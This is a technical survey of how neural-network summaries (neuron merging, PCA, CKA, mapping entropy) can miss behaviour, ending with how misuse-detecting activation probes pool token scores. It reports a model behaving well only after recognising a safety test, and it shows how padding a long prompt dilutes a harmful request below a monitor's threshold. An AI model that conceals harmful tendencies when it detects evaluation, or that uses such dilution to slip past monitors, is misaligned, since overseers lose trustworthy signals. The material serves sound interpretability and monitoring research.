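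Accuracy was a poor guide to how many neurons could be removed before proofs about the smaller network stopped applying to the original. A classifier of handwritten digits with six layers of 300 neurons could lose 39.9% of its neurons while test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. For a network of the same size, the verification program could prove robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, proofs on the smaller network transferred to the original for 195 images, and the whole process took 36 minutes. With 18.1% removed, proofs transferred for 63 images, and with 19.4% removed, for none. The program could still prove that this last network was robust on 196 images, but the differences between merged neurons were too large for any of those proofs to transfer.

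Interval networks represent the error within the network by replacing single weights with ranges. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020), by Prabhakar and Afzal, gives each merged neuron ranges that cover the weights of the neurons it replaces. In the two-neuron example, the incoming weights become the ranges 1 to 3 and 1 to 2. The outgoing weights, 1 and 2, give a range of 1 to 2, which doubles to 2 to 4 because the merged neuron replaces two neurons. At (1, 1), its activation lies between 2 and 5 and the output between 4 and 20, which contains the true value of 11 and gives a lower bound as well as an upper one. *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the original proof covers only ReLU networks with intervals, and extends the approach to other activation functions and other ways of representing ranges.

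Considering only a small set of inputs gives much narrower ranges. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) first calculate a range for each neuron's activation over the chosen inputs. They then remove neurons whose ranges are narrow and close together, and add the ranges of the removed neurons' contributions to the next layer's constants. The same arithmetic works for h₁ and h₂, even though their values are not especially close. If both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, then h₁ is between 2.7 and 3.3 and h₂ is between 3.6 and 4.4. Replacing both by these ranges puts the output between 9.9 and 12.1.

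Ladner and Althoff kept an average of 5% to 15% of the neurons in digit classifiers with two to six layers of 256 neurons. They could still verify every image they tested, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1% of its range. Each reduced network is valid only for the chosen set of inputs and its subsets, so it doesn't describe how the original behaves in general, and another image generally requires another reduced network.

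*Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds a similar operation to the merging rule of Elboher and colleagues. It replaces a neuron with a constant chosen so that the output never decreases. For inputs between 0 and 1, h₂ is at most 4, so the constant 4 can replace it. The new output, h₁ + 8, matches the original at (1, 1) but is 8 at (0, 0), where the original is 0.

### The size of network that verification can handle

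Recent work still uses small networks. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) used merging to explain the decisions of image classifiers. They looked for a set of pixels that is sufficient for a decision, meaning that no permitted change to the other pixels can alter the label while these stay fixed. They also wanted the set to be minimal, so that removing any pixel would break the guarantee. Their algorithm first tries to exclude each pixel using a heavily merged network and splits neurons only when that fails. A set that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original, but it may contain pixels that the original doesn't need.

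On three standard sets of small images (digits, everyday objects and traffic signs), this took 36% to 56% less time than working on the original network throughout. It still took about two minutes per image for digits and nearly three hours for traffic signs. Bassan and colleagues say that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

Two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, check a set of pixels on a sample of changes instead of proving that it is sufficient. The sets that Anchors found were sufficient for 25% of the digit images and 3% of the object images, compared with 22% and 0% for SIS. Most sets that looked sufficient on the sample failed for some other permitted change.

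*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers networks that process a sequence one step at a time, with 16 to 128 hidden units. It refines the estimated ranges of the neurons' activations instead of merging neurons. Refinement produced tighter guarantees but always took longer than using the unrefined ranges, and the time grew with the number of steps.

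The largest digit classifier that Ashok and colleagues reduced had six layers of 1,000 neurons each. Verifying the original timed out after an hour, while verifying the reduced network took less than 21 minutes. The proof covered only the reduced network, which they suggested using in place of the original. Even a small language model such as LLaMA-3.2-1B has layers wider than 1,000 neurons.

In transformers, attention is an obstacle as well as size. The merging rule of Elboher and colleagues relies on each neuron affecting the output in a fixed direction. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so raising one activation may raise the output on one text and lower it on another. The rule therefore doesn't apply directly, and researchers who prove properties of trained transformers use other methods.

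### Selecting neurons by mapping entropy

In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) use mapping entropy to choose which neurons to remove, without specifying a property to prove or an output to preserve. The measure comes from the study of large biological molecules, where researchers use it to decide which atoms to keep in a simplified description.

They first run a network on many inputs and record only whether each hidden neuron's activation is positive or negative. Each input gives a pattern φ of signs, and p(φ) is the share of inputs that produce it. They then choose a subset of neurons to keep. Patterns that differ only in the other neurons now look the same, so their shares add up to a single total. To measure the loss, Mele and colleagues divide this total equally among the patterns that were merged, which gives a rebuilt distribution p̄(φ).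 The mapping entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and rebuilt distributions,

S = Σ p(φ) log [p(φ) / p̄(φ)],

where the sum runs over all patterns. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a given number of neurons to keep, the best subset is the one with the lowest mapping entropy. Mele and colleagues try every subset in small layers and use a random search in larger ones.

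A subset of neurons can have a low mapping entropy even if it contains no information about the dropped neurons. Suppose a layer has two independent neurons, a and b, where a is positive on half of the inputs and b on a tenth of them. The four patterns have shares of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. If a researcher keeps a, the rebuilt distribution gives every pattern a share of 0.25, and the mapping entropy is about 0.37. If the researcher keeps b, the rebuilt distribution is exact and the mapping entropy is 0, because the rebuilding step divides each total equally and a is positive half the time. The best one-neuron subset by this measure is therefore b, even though b contains no information about a. If the network's answer depends on a, keeping only b preserves the distribution of patterns but loses the information needed to determine the answer.

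### Copies of known neurons

Mele and colleagues first applied the method to networks in which they knew what each neuron did. They used a small "teacher" network to define a task and a larger "student" network to perform it. One teacher had 2 hidden neurons and its student had 10, while another teacher had 5 and its student had 25. In both students, a group of five neurons corresponded to each teacher neuron, so a useful summary should include at least one neuron from each group.

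The method succeeded when the student neurons were exact copies of teacher neurons. It had no information about the teacher, but its best subset of two neurons in the smaller student, and of five in the larger, contained one copy of each teacher neuron.

Small differences between the copies were enough to change this. Mele and colleagues measured how far the neurons departed from exact copies on a scale from 0 to 1. With a mismatch of about 0.1, the best two-neuron subset contained two copies of the same teacher neuron and none of the other. Two students trained in the ordinary way ended with a mismatch of about 0.04. The smallest subset with equal numbers from every group then had 4 of the 10 neurons in one student and 15 of the 25 in the other. They interpret the larger subsets as a measure of the remaining variation among the copies, but the two-neuron summary of the trained student leaves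 out half of the teacher.

### Two sufficient groups, one selected

Another experiment shows that a summary can omit a whole way of solving a task. Mele and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to distinguish two kinds of signal, each a list of 50 numbers. They drew the signals from a Gaussian process, a random process that makes neighbouring numbers similar, and then distorted them. In one kind, the similarity extended further along the list than in the other.

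During training, the hidden neurons split into 15 localised neurons, whose weights were concentrated on a small part of the signal, and 15 oscillatory neurons, whose weights alternated in sign across it. Either group alone was enough to separate the two classes.

The best subsets nearly always came from just one group, but the group depended on the stage of training and the number of neurons kept. After 100 passes through the training data, the method selected almost only localised neurons for subsets of any size. After 1,000 passes, it still selected localised neurons for very small subsets, but almost only oscillatory ones for subsets of about ten or more.

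For subsets of 15, the reversal happened because the localised group's mapping entropy rose from about 0.26 after 100 passes to about 0.38 after 1,000, while the oscillatory group's stayed between about 0.31 and 0.33. Both groups were close to 0.32 after about 200 passes. A broader search of the possible subsets of 15 found that mapping entropy was generally lowest in subsets dominated by one group, so the lack of mixed subsets was not an accident of the random search.

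A researcher who kept 12 neurons from the fully trained network might therefore conclude that it recognises signals by their oscillations, while one who kept four might conclude that it uses small parts of the signal. Each would have found neurons that help with the task but missed another group that can do it alone. This matters if the researcher wants to remove or monitor a behaviour, because disabling one group would leave the other able to produce it. The two groups could also give the same answers on ordinary inputs but different answers on unusual ones, where the omitted group might determine the network's output. Mele and colleagues did not test for this.

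### How well the selected neurons perform

Mele and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons could perform the task by themselves. On the artificial signals, the best subsets of 8 or 12 neurons were consistently more accurate than typical random subsets of the same size. The advantage shrank at 15 and 18 neurons and disappeared at 22.

These results required adjusting the constant added to the network's output after removing neurons. Without this adjustment, all the reduced networks would have had an accuracy close to 50%, because they would have put almost every signal in the same class. The selected neurons retained information that separates the classes but didn't reproduce the original network's output, so the unadjusted subset is a poor summary by the standard of causal abstraction.

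Mele and colleagues also trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to distinguish randomly shifted images of handwritten 1s and 7s. Subsets of about 3 to 12 neurons chosen using mapping entropy were usually more accurate than most random subsets, while larger ones had no clear advantage. The study left comparisons with pruning methods that use weights, gradients or correct answers to later work, so the results don't establish that mapping entropy is a better way to choose neurons than the usual ones.

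These tests all measure average accuracy on two common classes, and none measures rare behaviour. The experiment on artificial signals used 15,000 training examples, so a pattern that occurs on one input in 100,000 would probably be missing, in which case it could not affect the selection. Recording only signs also discards the size of an activation. In a network whose activations have no upper limit, a neuron that usually outputs 0.1 and occasionally outputs 50 would look constant.

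Mele and colleagues leave larger networks and transformers to future work and expect these to require more general summaries than subsets of neurons. The definition of mapping entropy also causes a problem in wide layers. Thirty neurons already have about a billion possible sign patterns, and in a layer with thousands of neurons almost every input would produce its own pattern. With N inputs, each pattern would then have a share of 1/N. Dividing each merged total equally among the observed patterns merged into it would give 1/N again, so every subset of neurons would have a mapping entropy of zero and the method could not choose among them.

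## Dimensionality reduction, clustering and similarity scores

Researchers can also describe a layer by a few directions, each combining many neurons, or sort its activation vectors into a few clusters, instead of choosing which neurons to keep. These methods still work in layers too wide for mapping entropy, and they are common in research on language models. They keep what varies most across the sampled inputs, but a network's behaviour can depend on what they discard.

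### Principal components and cluster centres

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts with a layer's activation vectors on a sample of inputs and subtracts their mean. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A researcher keeps the first k of these directions, called principal components, and replaces each vector x by

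x̂ = m + (v₁·(x − m))v₁ + … + (vₖ·(x − m))vₖ,

where m is the mean, each v is a component of length 1, and the dot product v·(x − m) measures how far the vector extends along v. No other k directions give a smaller average squared distance between x and x̂. This distance equals the total variance along the discarded components, so researchers usually report the share of variance that the kept components explain.

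Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the table of activations, with one row per input, as a product of three matrices, UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions, and the diagonal entries of Σ measure how large the activations are along each one. If the researcher subtracts the mean first, these directions are the principal components. Otherwise, the top directions are those with the largest average squared values, which may mostly reflect the mean.

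K-means clustering replaces each vector with the nearest of k centres. The goal is to choose centres that minimise the average squared distance between the vectors and their centres. The usual algorithm assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes, which can happen at a grouping that isn't the best one.

Researchers still use PCA regularly. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examines how different biases shift the activations of Llama-3.1-8B when the model acts as a judge. The largest component explained 39% to 47% of the variance in these shifts, and the top five explained at least 83% for every type of bias. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about harm, averages the activations of Qwen3-4B over each prompt. It then uses the first 119 components, which explained 95% of the variance, to estimate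 how well any linear method could predict the human ratings. That estimate leaves out any information about harm in the other 5%.

### Why a small variance can have a large effect

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit a is always 10 or −10, unit b is always 1 or −1, and the four combinations are equally common. The variances are 100 and 1, so PCA with one component keeps a, drops b and explains 99% of the variance. K-means with two clusters puts the centres at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), which also removes b. If the next layer computes a + 20b and the network outputs "yes" when the result is positive, the output depends only on b, which both summaries have removed.

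| a | b | Original output | Output after dropping b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | −1 | −10 | 10 |
| −10 | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| −10 | −1 | −30 | −10 |

The simplified network gives the wrong answer on half of the inputs. If the next layer applies weights w to the activation vector, a component v with variance λ contributes λ(w·v)² to the variance of the output. In the example, a contributes 100 × 1² = 100 and b contributes 1 × 20² = 400. PCA uses λ but not w. In a deep network, a researcher can't simply look up w, because the effect of a small change in activation can differ between inputs.

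The ranking of components also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If a researcher multiplied b by 100 and divided its outgoing weight by 100, the network would compute the same outputs, but b would have a variance of 10,000, so PCA would keep it and drop a. PCA and k-means both minimise average error, so neither limits the error on any single input, and both would usually drop the unit that fires once in 100,000 inputs.

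In language models, a component's variance can differ from its importance. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case study in which individual components were removed at certain layers. Removing the largest one mainly stripped the format of the response, so that the model answered directly. The second and third seemed to matter more for drawing a conclusion from the reasoning, and the fourth through tenth had little influence.

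Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used language models' activations to predict brain activity in people listening to speech. When they chose directions for this task, 1% to 3% of the original number of dimensions predicted brain activity as well as the full vectors. PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, needed substantially more dimensions, so those directions were not the most useful for this prediction.

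### Simplified models on unfamiliar brackets

A summary can also match a network closely on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket still open. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep.

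The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and it gives the most weight to the earlier tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with its query. The trained models seemed to use an algorithm that people had already written for this task. The first layer computed how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second used this depth to find the opening bracket that needed closing.

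Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries in the second layer, which had 32 dimensions. They fitted an SVD to those from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the first few directions. In a separate test, they replaced each key and query by its nearest k-means centre. They then ran the simplified models and compared their predictions with the originals' on three kinds of test:

- **Familiar structures.** The sequence of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, but with other bracket types. The original models were perfect. With only four dimensions, the simplified models made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time.
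- **Unseen structures.** The sequence of opening and closing brackets was new. The originals were still almost perfect, but the simplified models often made different predictions.
- **Unseen depths.** The brackets were nested up to 20 deep. The originals were right about 75% of the time, and agreement with the simplified models was again worse than on familiar structures. With eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths of 11 and 12 in some cases that the original got right.

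The familiar sequences were also much shorter than the training sequences, which could have made them easier. Friedman and colleagues therefore tested short and long unseen structures separately.

The errors suggest what the simplification lost. Matching brackets are always at the same depth, so a model can rule out half of the candidates by checking whether the depth is odd or even. One of the leading directions encoded this distinction. On new structures, the simplified models tended to choose an earlier bracket whose depth differed from the correct one by an even number. They kept a coarse version of depth but lost the finer version that the original model needed. A researcher who looked only at the leading directions would have found a plausible algorithm but underestimated how well the model carried it out.

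By contrast, another simplification overstates the model's reliability on deeply nested brackets. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer give all its attention to the token with the highest score, which requires no sample of activations. The simplified model closely matched the original except on unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate. In some of these cases, the original had given the correct bracket the highest score but made a mistake because it also paid attention to other brackets.

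### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD experiment with four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which were not in the training data. It was no lower on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code, perhaps because the next bracket can often be predicted from the surrounding code.

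The gap between Java and the other languages was small for spaces and keywords but larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. With 16 dimensions, simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying requires the head to identify an exact earlier position, so an approximation that is good enough for predicting a space may not be good enough for copying a name.

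These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expected that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

One possible cause is the sample. An SVD fitted to brackets nested at most 10 deep may discard a direction that the model uses only at greater depths, so adding deeper examples might reduce the gap. The choice of sample also affects these methods on tabular data. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) resampled tabular data sets or added noise to them and found that popular interpretation methods, including dimensionality reduction and clustering, often gave unstable results. They did not use data from inside language models.

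A better sample would not help if the network represents an important feature only weakly, even on inputs where it uses that feature.

### An easy feature hides a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied this possibility in networks trained to compute several independent features. In the simplest experiment, they gave a four-layer network 32 binary inputs. They trained one output to match a single input, which is easy, and another to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even, which is harder because changing any one of the four changes the answer.

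The network learned both tasks perfectly, including on examples it had not seen in training, but the last layer before the outputs represented the two features very unequally. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard feature about 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature is invisible.

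Lampinen, Chan and Hermann then kept only the largest components and let the network finish its computation. With two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. When they removed the largest components instead, the network lost the easy feature before the hard one. Training networks on more easy features moved the hard feature to still lower-ranked components.

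The hard feature, though weakly represented, still controlled the network's behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the activations predicted with and without each feature, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This switched the network's answer about that feature on every test input. Only extremely large changes also affected its answer about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one, so this network's output was more sensitive to the direction with less variance.

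Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance due to that feature keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. When the researchers taught the network the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed but did not close. The network can also build a hard feature from intermediate results in several ways, which spreads that feature's variance over more directions.

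A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network computed both perfectly. Some of this difference follows from the formula for variance. A feature that is present with probability p, and moves the activation vector by a distance s whenever it is present, adds p(1 − p)s² to the variance, which is 0.25s² at p = 0.5 and 0.09s² at p = 0.1.

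The direction of the bias varies. With one common training method, moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that hard features always have low variance. Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAEs have the same problem, because training on squared reconstruction error also favours high-variance features.

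### How similarity scores work

Researchers often want to compare two layers or two networks, for example to find out whether a larger model has learned the same things as a smaller one. They can't compare the networks unit by unit, because unit 5 in one doesn't generally correspond to unit 5 in the other. A similarity score instead reduces the two sets of activations to a single number.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed one of the most widely used scores, centred kernel alignment (CKA), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X and Y be the activations of two layers on the same inputs, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. The linear version is

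CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent method is to make a table for each layer that shows how similar its activations are on every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change if a researcher rotates either activation space or multiplies all its activations by the same number.

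CKA became popular partly because it passed a basic test, which is to match the corresponding layers of two networks with the same architecture trained from different random starting weights. These layers should be similar, and *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) notes that CKA reliably matched them while several other scores did not.

But CKA gives even more weight to large components than PCA does. If a researcher compares a layer with a copy of itself that keeps only the first k components, the formula reduces to

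CKA = √[(λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)],

where the λs are the variances of all d components. The variances are squared, so small ones almost vanish. In the example with units a and b, dropping b gives √(10,000/10,001), or about 0.99995, even though the network then answers half of the inputs wrongly.

### What can change without changing the score

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this weakness in BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews using what was left. For each score, they counted a deletion as detectable if it changed the score by more than the distance between networks trained from different random starting weights.

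| Score | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. The probe had therefore lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA changed detectably. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, whose activations rise and fall together.

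Projection-weighted CCA looks best in this table but failed a different test. By its measure, the seventh layers of two networks with different random starting weights were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same network. Ding and colleagues then checked how well each score tracked differences in what the networks could do, and the Procrustes distance did consistently well. Some scores could predict differences between networks in accuracy on unfamiliar data, but in one set of cases none did significantly better than chance.

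CKA can also change a lot when behaviour stays the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found that in many cases it was easy to alter the score while preserving what a network does. Suppose a researcher adds a third unit to the example with units a and b. The new unit has a variance of 10,000, is uncorrelated with the other two, and isn't used by any later layer. Every output stays the same, but the CKA between the old layer and the new one is only about 0.01.

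Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report a related problem with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that also compares tables of pairwise similarities. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features also looked more like networks trained on easier features of the same inputs than like other networks with exactly the same training. A high similarity score between a new model and one that has passed a safety review therefore wouldn't show that the two behave in the same way.

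### One component can dominate a large model

Most of these experiments used small networks or early language models. In larger models, the imbalance between components can be much greater. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the largest principal component explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

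They attribute this to massive activations, the huge values that Sun and colleagues studied, which create enormous variance between the few tokens where they occur and all the others. Leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the largest component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

If a summary almost perfectly reproduces a component with a share w of the variance, its overall error is about 1 − w times its error on everything else. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the largest component, so its error there was about 890 times its overall error. CKA would be even less informative. If one component has 99.9% of the variance, deleting all the others leaves CKA above 0.99999.

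The dominant component also distorted the search for important features. Researchers often rank an SAE's features by how much worse the model predicts text when they delete each one. When Delisle and Tan retrained the GPT-2 SAE from different starting weights, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no close match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An SAE can build the dominant component from many different combinations of features whose other parts cancel out, and each training run produces a different combination. Deleting one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important.

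Delisle and Tan solved much of this by removing the dominant component before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. At best, replacing the original activations with the SAE's output damaged the model's predictions 44% less than before. The two Gemma models, where the largest component explained only 70% and 78% of the variance, did not have the problem. Even after the correction, a substantial part of the remaining variance was unexplained.

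### Single weights with a large effect

A dominant component can come from a tiny part of the network. According to Delisle and Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that some individual weights in the early layers of language models generate massive activations, and that removing these "super weights" can severely degrade a model's performance. A simplified description of a layer could therefore reproduce millions of weights accurately but fail to describe a working model because it omits one super weight.

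With super weights, unlike in the earlier experiments, the model needs the largest component, so discarding it as uninformative is a mistake. Nearly everything specific to the input is still in the other components, and a summary that keeps only the largest one loses it.

### Small components that control what a model reports

An Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provides evidence that low-variance parts of a large model's activations can have specific and important effects. The researchers calculated a direction for each vocabulary token by measuring how a small change in activation affects the chance that the model produces that token, now or later, and averaging over 1,000 prompts. The part of an activation that a few of these directions can reproduce, which they call its J-space component, never accounted for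 more than 10% of the variance.

They then made vectors for individual concepts by recording the activation after a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part typically contained 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance. To test which part controlled the model's answers, they asked the model to think of an item in a category such as sports and, inside the network, swapped its choice for another item. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the other parts, which contained about 93% of the variance.

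This comparison favours the J-space in two ways. The researchers chose its directions for their effect on the model's words, and they scaled both parts to the same size, which made the J-space part larger than it normally is. But they also found that when they suppressed the J-space, the model's more complex reasoning suffered, though it could still speak fluently and recall simple facts.

In some safety tests, the J-space contained signs that the model had recognised it was being tested, such as the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. A summary that kept 90% of the variance could have left out the whole J-space, including the evidence that the model was behaving well because it had recognised a test.

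## Averaging over the tokens of a text

The methods so far take one activation vector at a time. A transformer produces a vector for every token at every layer, so a researcher who wants a single answer about a whole text has to combine, or "pool", hundreds or even a million of them. AI companies use probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, to check users' prompts for misuse. Running a probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The choice of pooling rule can determine whether a probe detects a harmful request that takes up only a small part of a long prompt.

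### Six pooling rules

The simplest probe is linear. It scores each token j by taking the dot product of the token's activation vector xⱼ with learned weights w, so sⱼ = w·xⱼ. A high score suggests that the text has the property the probe is meant to detect. A pooling rule combines the scores of all n tokens into one score for the text, which the monitor compares with a threshold. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling rules.

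| Pooling | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Last token | sₙ |
| Maximum | The largest of s₁, …, sₙ |
| Rolling window | The largest mean of k neighbouring scores, (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) / k |
| Softmax | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/t) / Σ exp(sᵢ/t) |
| Attention | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σ exp(q·xᵢ) |

With a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the vectors and scoring the average. Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. At a high temperature t, all tokens count almost equally, as in the mean. As t approaches 0, the result approaches the maximum score. Attention pooling learns a second set of weights, q, that determines how much each token counts, so the token with the highest score doesn't necessarily have the most influence. Last-token pooling can work because the model's attention carries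 information forward from earlier tokens, so the final vector may describe the whole text.

### How a long text dilutes a short signal

Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 20 tokens that score +5 each, while every other token scores −1. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = +0.2. If it has 1,000 tokens, the mean is (20 × 5 − 980)/1,000 = −0.88. With a threshold of zero, the monitor flags the short prompt and passes the long one, although both contain the same request. For a prompt of n tokens, the mean is −1 + 120/n, which is negative when n exceeds 120.

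The other rules give different results. In the table below, the 20 harmful tokens are consecutive, and ordinary text follows them.

| Pooling | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | −0.88 | −1.00 |
| Last token | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Softmax, t = 5 | 1.72 | −0.62 | −1.00 |
| Softmax, t = 1 | 4.94 | 4.35 | −0.95 |
| Rolling window of 40 tokens | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |

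At a temperature of 1, softmax pooling gives each harmful token e⁶, or about 403, times the weight of an ordinary one. This keeps the score above zero in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but the score falls below zero at about 40,000 tokens. Attention pooling has the same weakness, because its weights also add up to 1 over the whole text. If it gives harmful tokens any fixed multiple of the ordinary weight, the ordinary tokens in a long enough text will still outweigh them.

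Lowering the threshold stops helping when the prompt is long enough. In this example, a completely harmless prompt has a mean of −1, and at 1,000 tokens the harmful prompt's mean is 0.12 higher. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a threshold between the two means would separate the prompts well. At a million tokens, the gap is 0.00012 and the standard deviation is 0.001, about eight times the gap, so no threshold on the mean can separate them reliably.

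### How the maximum raises false alarms

The maximum does well in the example because no ordinary token scores above −1. Real probes occasionally score a harmless token above the threshold. Suppose each harmless token has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of this. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. A harmless prompt of a million tokens has ten such errors on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 99.995%.

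The chance of a false alarm per token would have to fall to about 1 in 100 million to bring the rate for million-token prompts back to 1%. A threshold that works on short prompts is therefore much too low for long ones. Neighbouring tokens in real text are related, so errors tend to cluster, and the rate should rise more slowly with prompt length than in this calculation.

A rolling window reduces the problem by requiring several high scores close together. In a window of ten tokens, one stray token at +5 among nine at −1 gives a mean of −0.4, below a threshold of zero, while ten harmful tokens in a row give a mean of +5. A rolling window works best when the evidence is concentrated in one passage. If only one token in five is harmful, the mean over ten tokens is just 0.2.

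### Pooling in prompts of up to a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these trade-offs at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, based on activations from the model's middle layer. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations.

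To make long test prompts, the researchers combined requests with the code of several software repositories. They put harmful requests before the code, after it or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000.

For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on separate validation prompts, none of which were long. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and a monitor should almost never flag ordinary users. They also trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

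| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling-window attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

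Every probe except the linear ones first passes each token's vector through a small neural network. MultiMax then applies several heads, each with its own weights, takes each head's maximum over the tokens, and adds these maxima. Rolling-window attention takes an attention-weighted mean within each window of ten tokens and keeps the largest mean.

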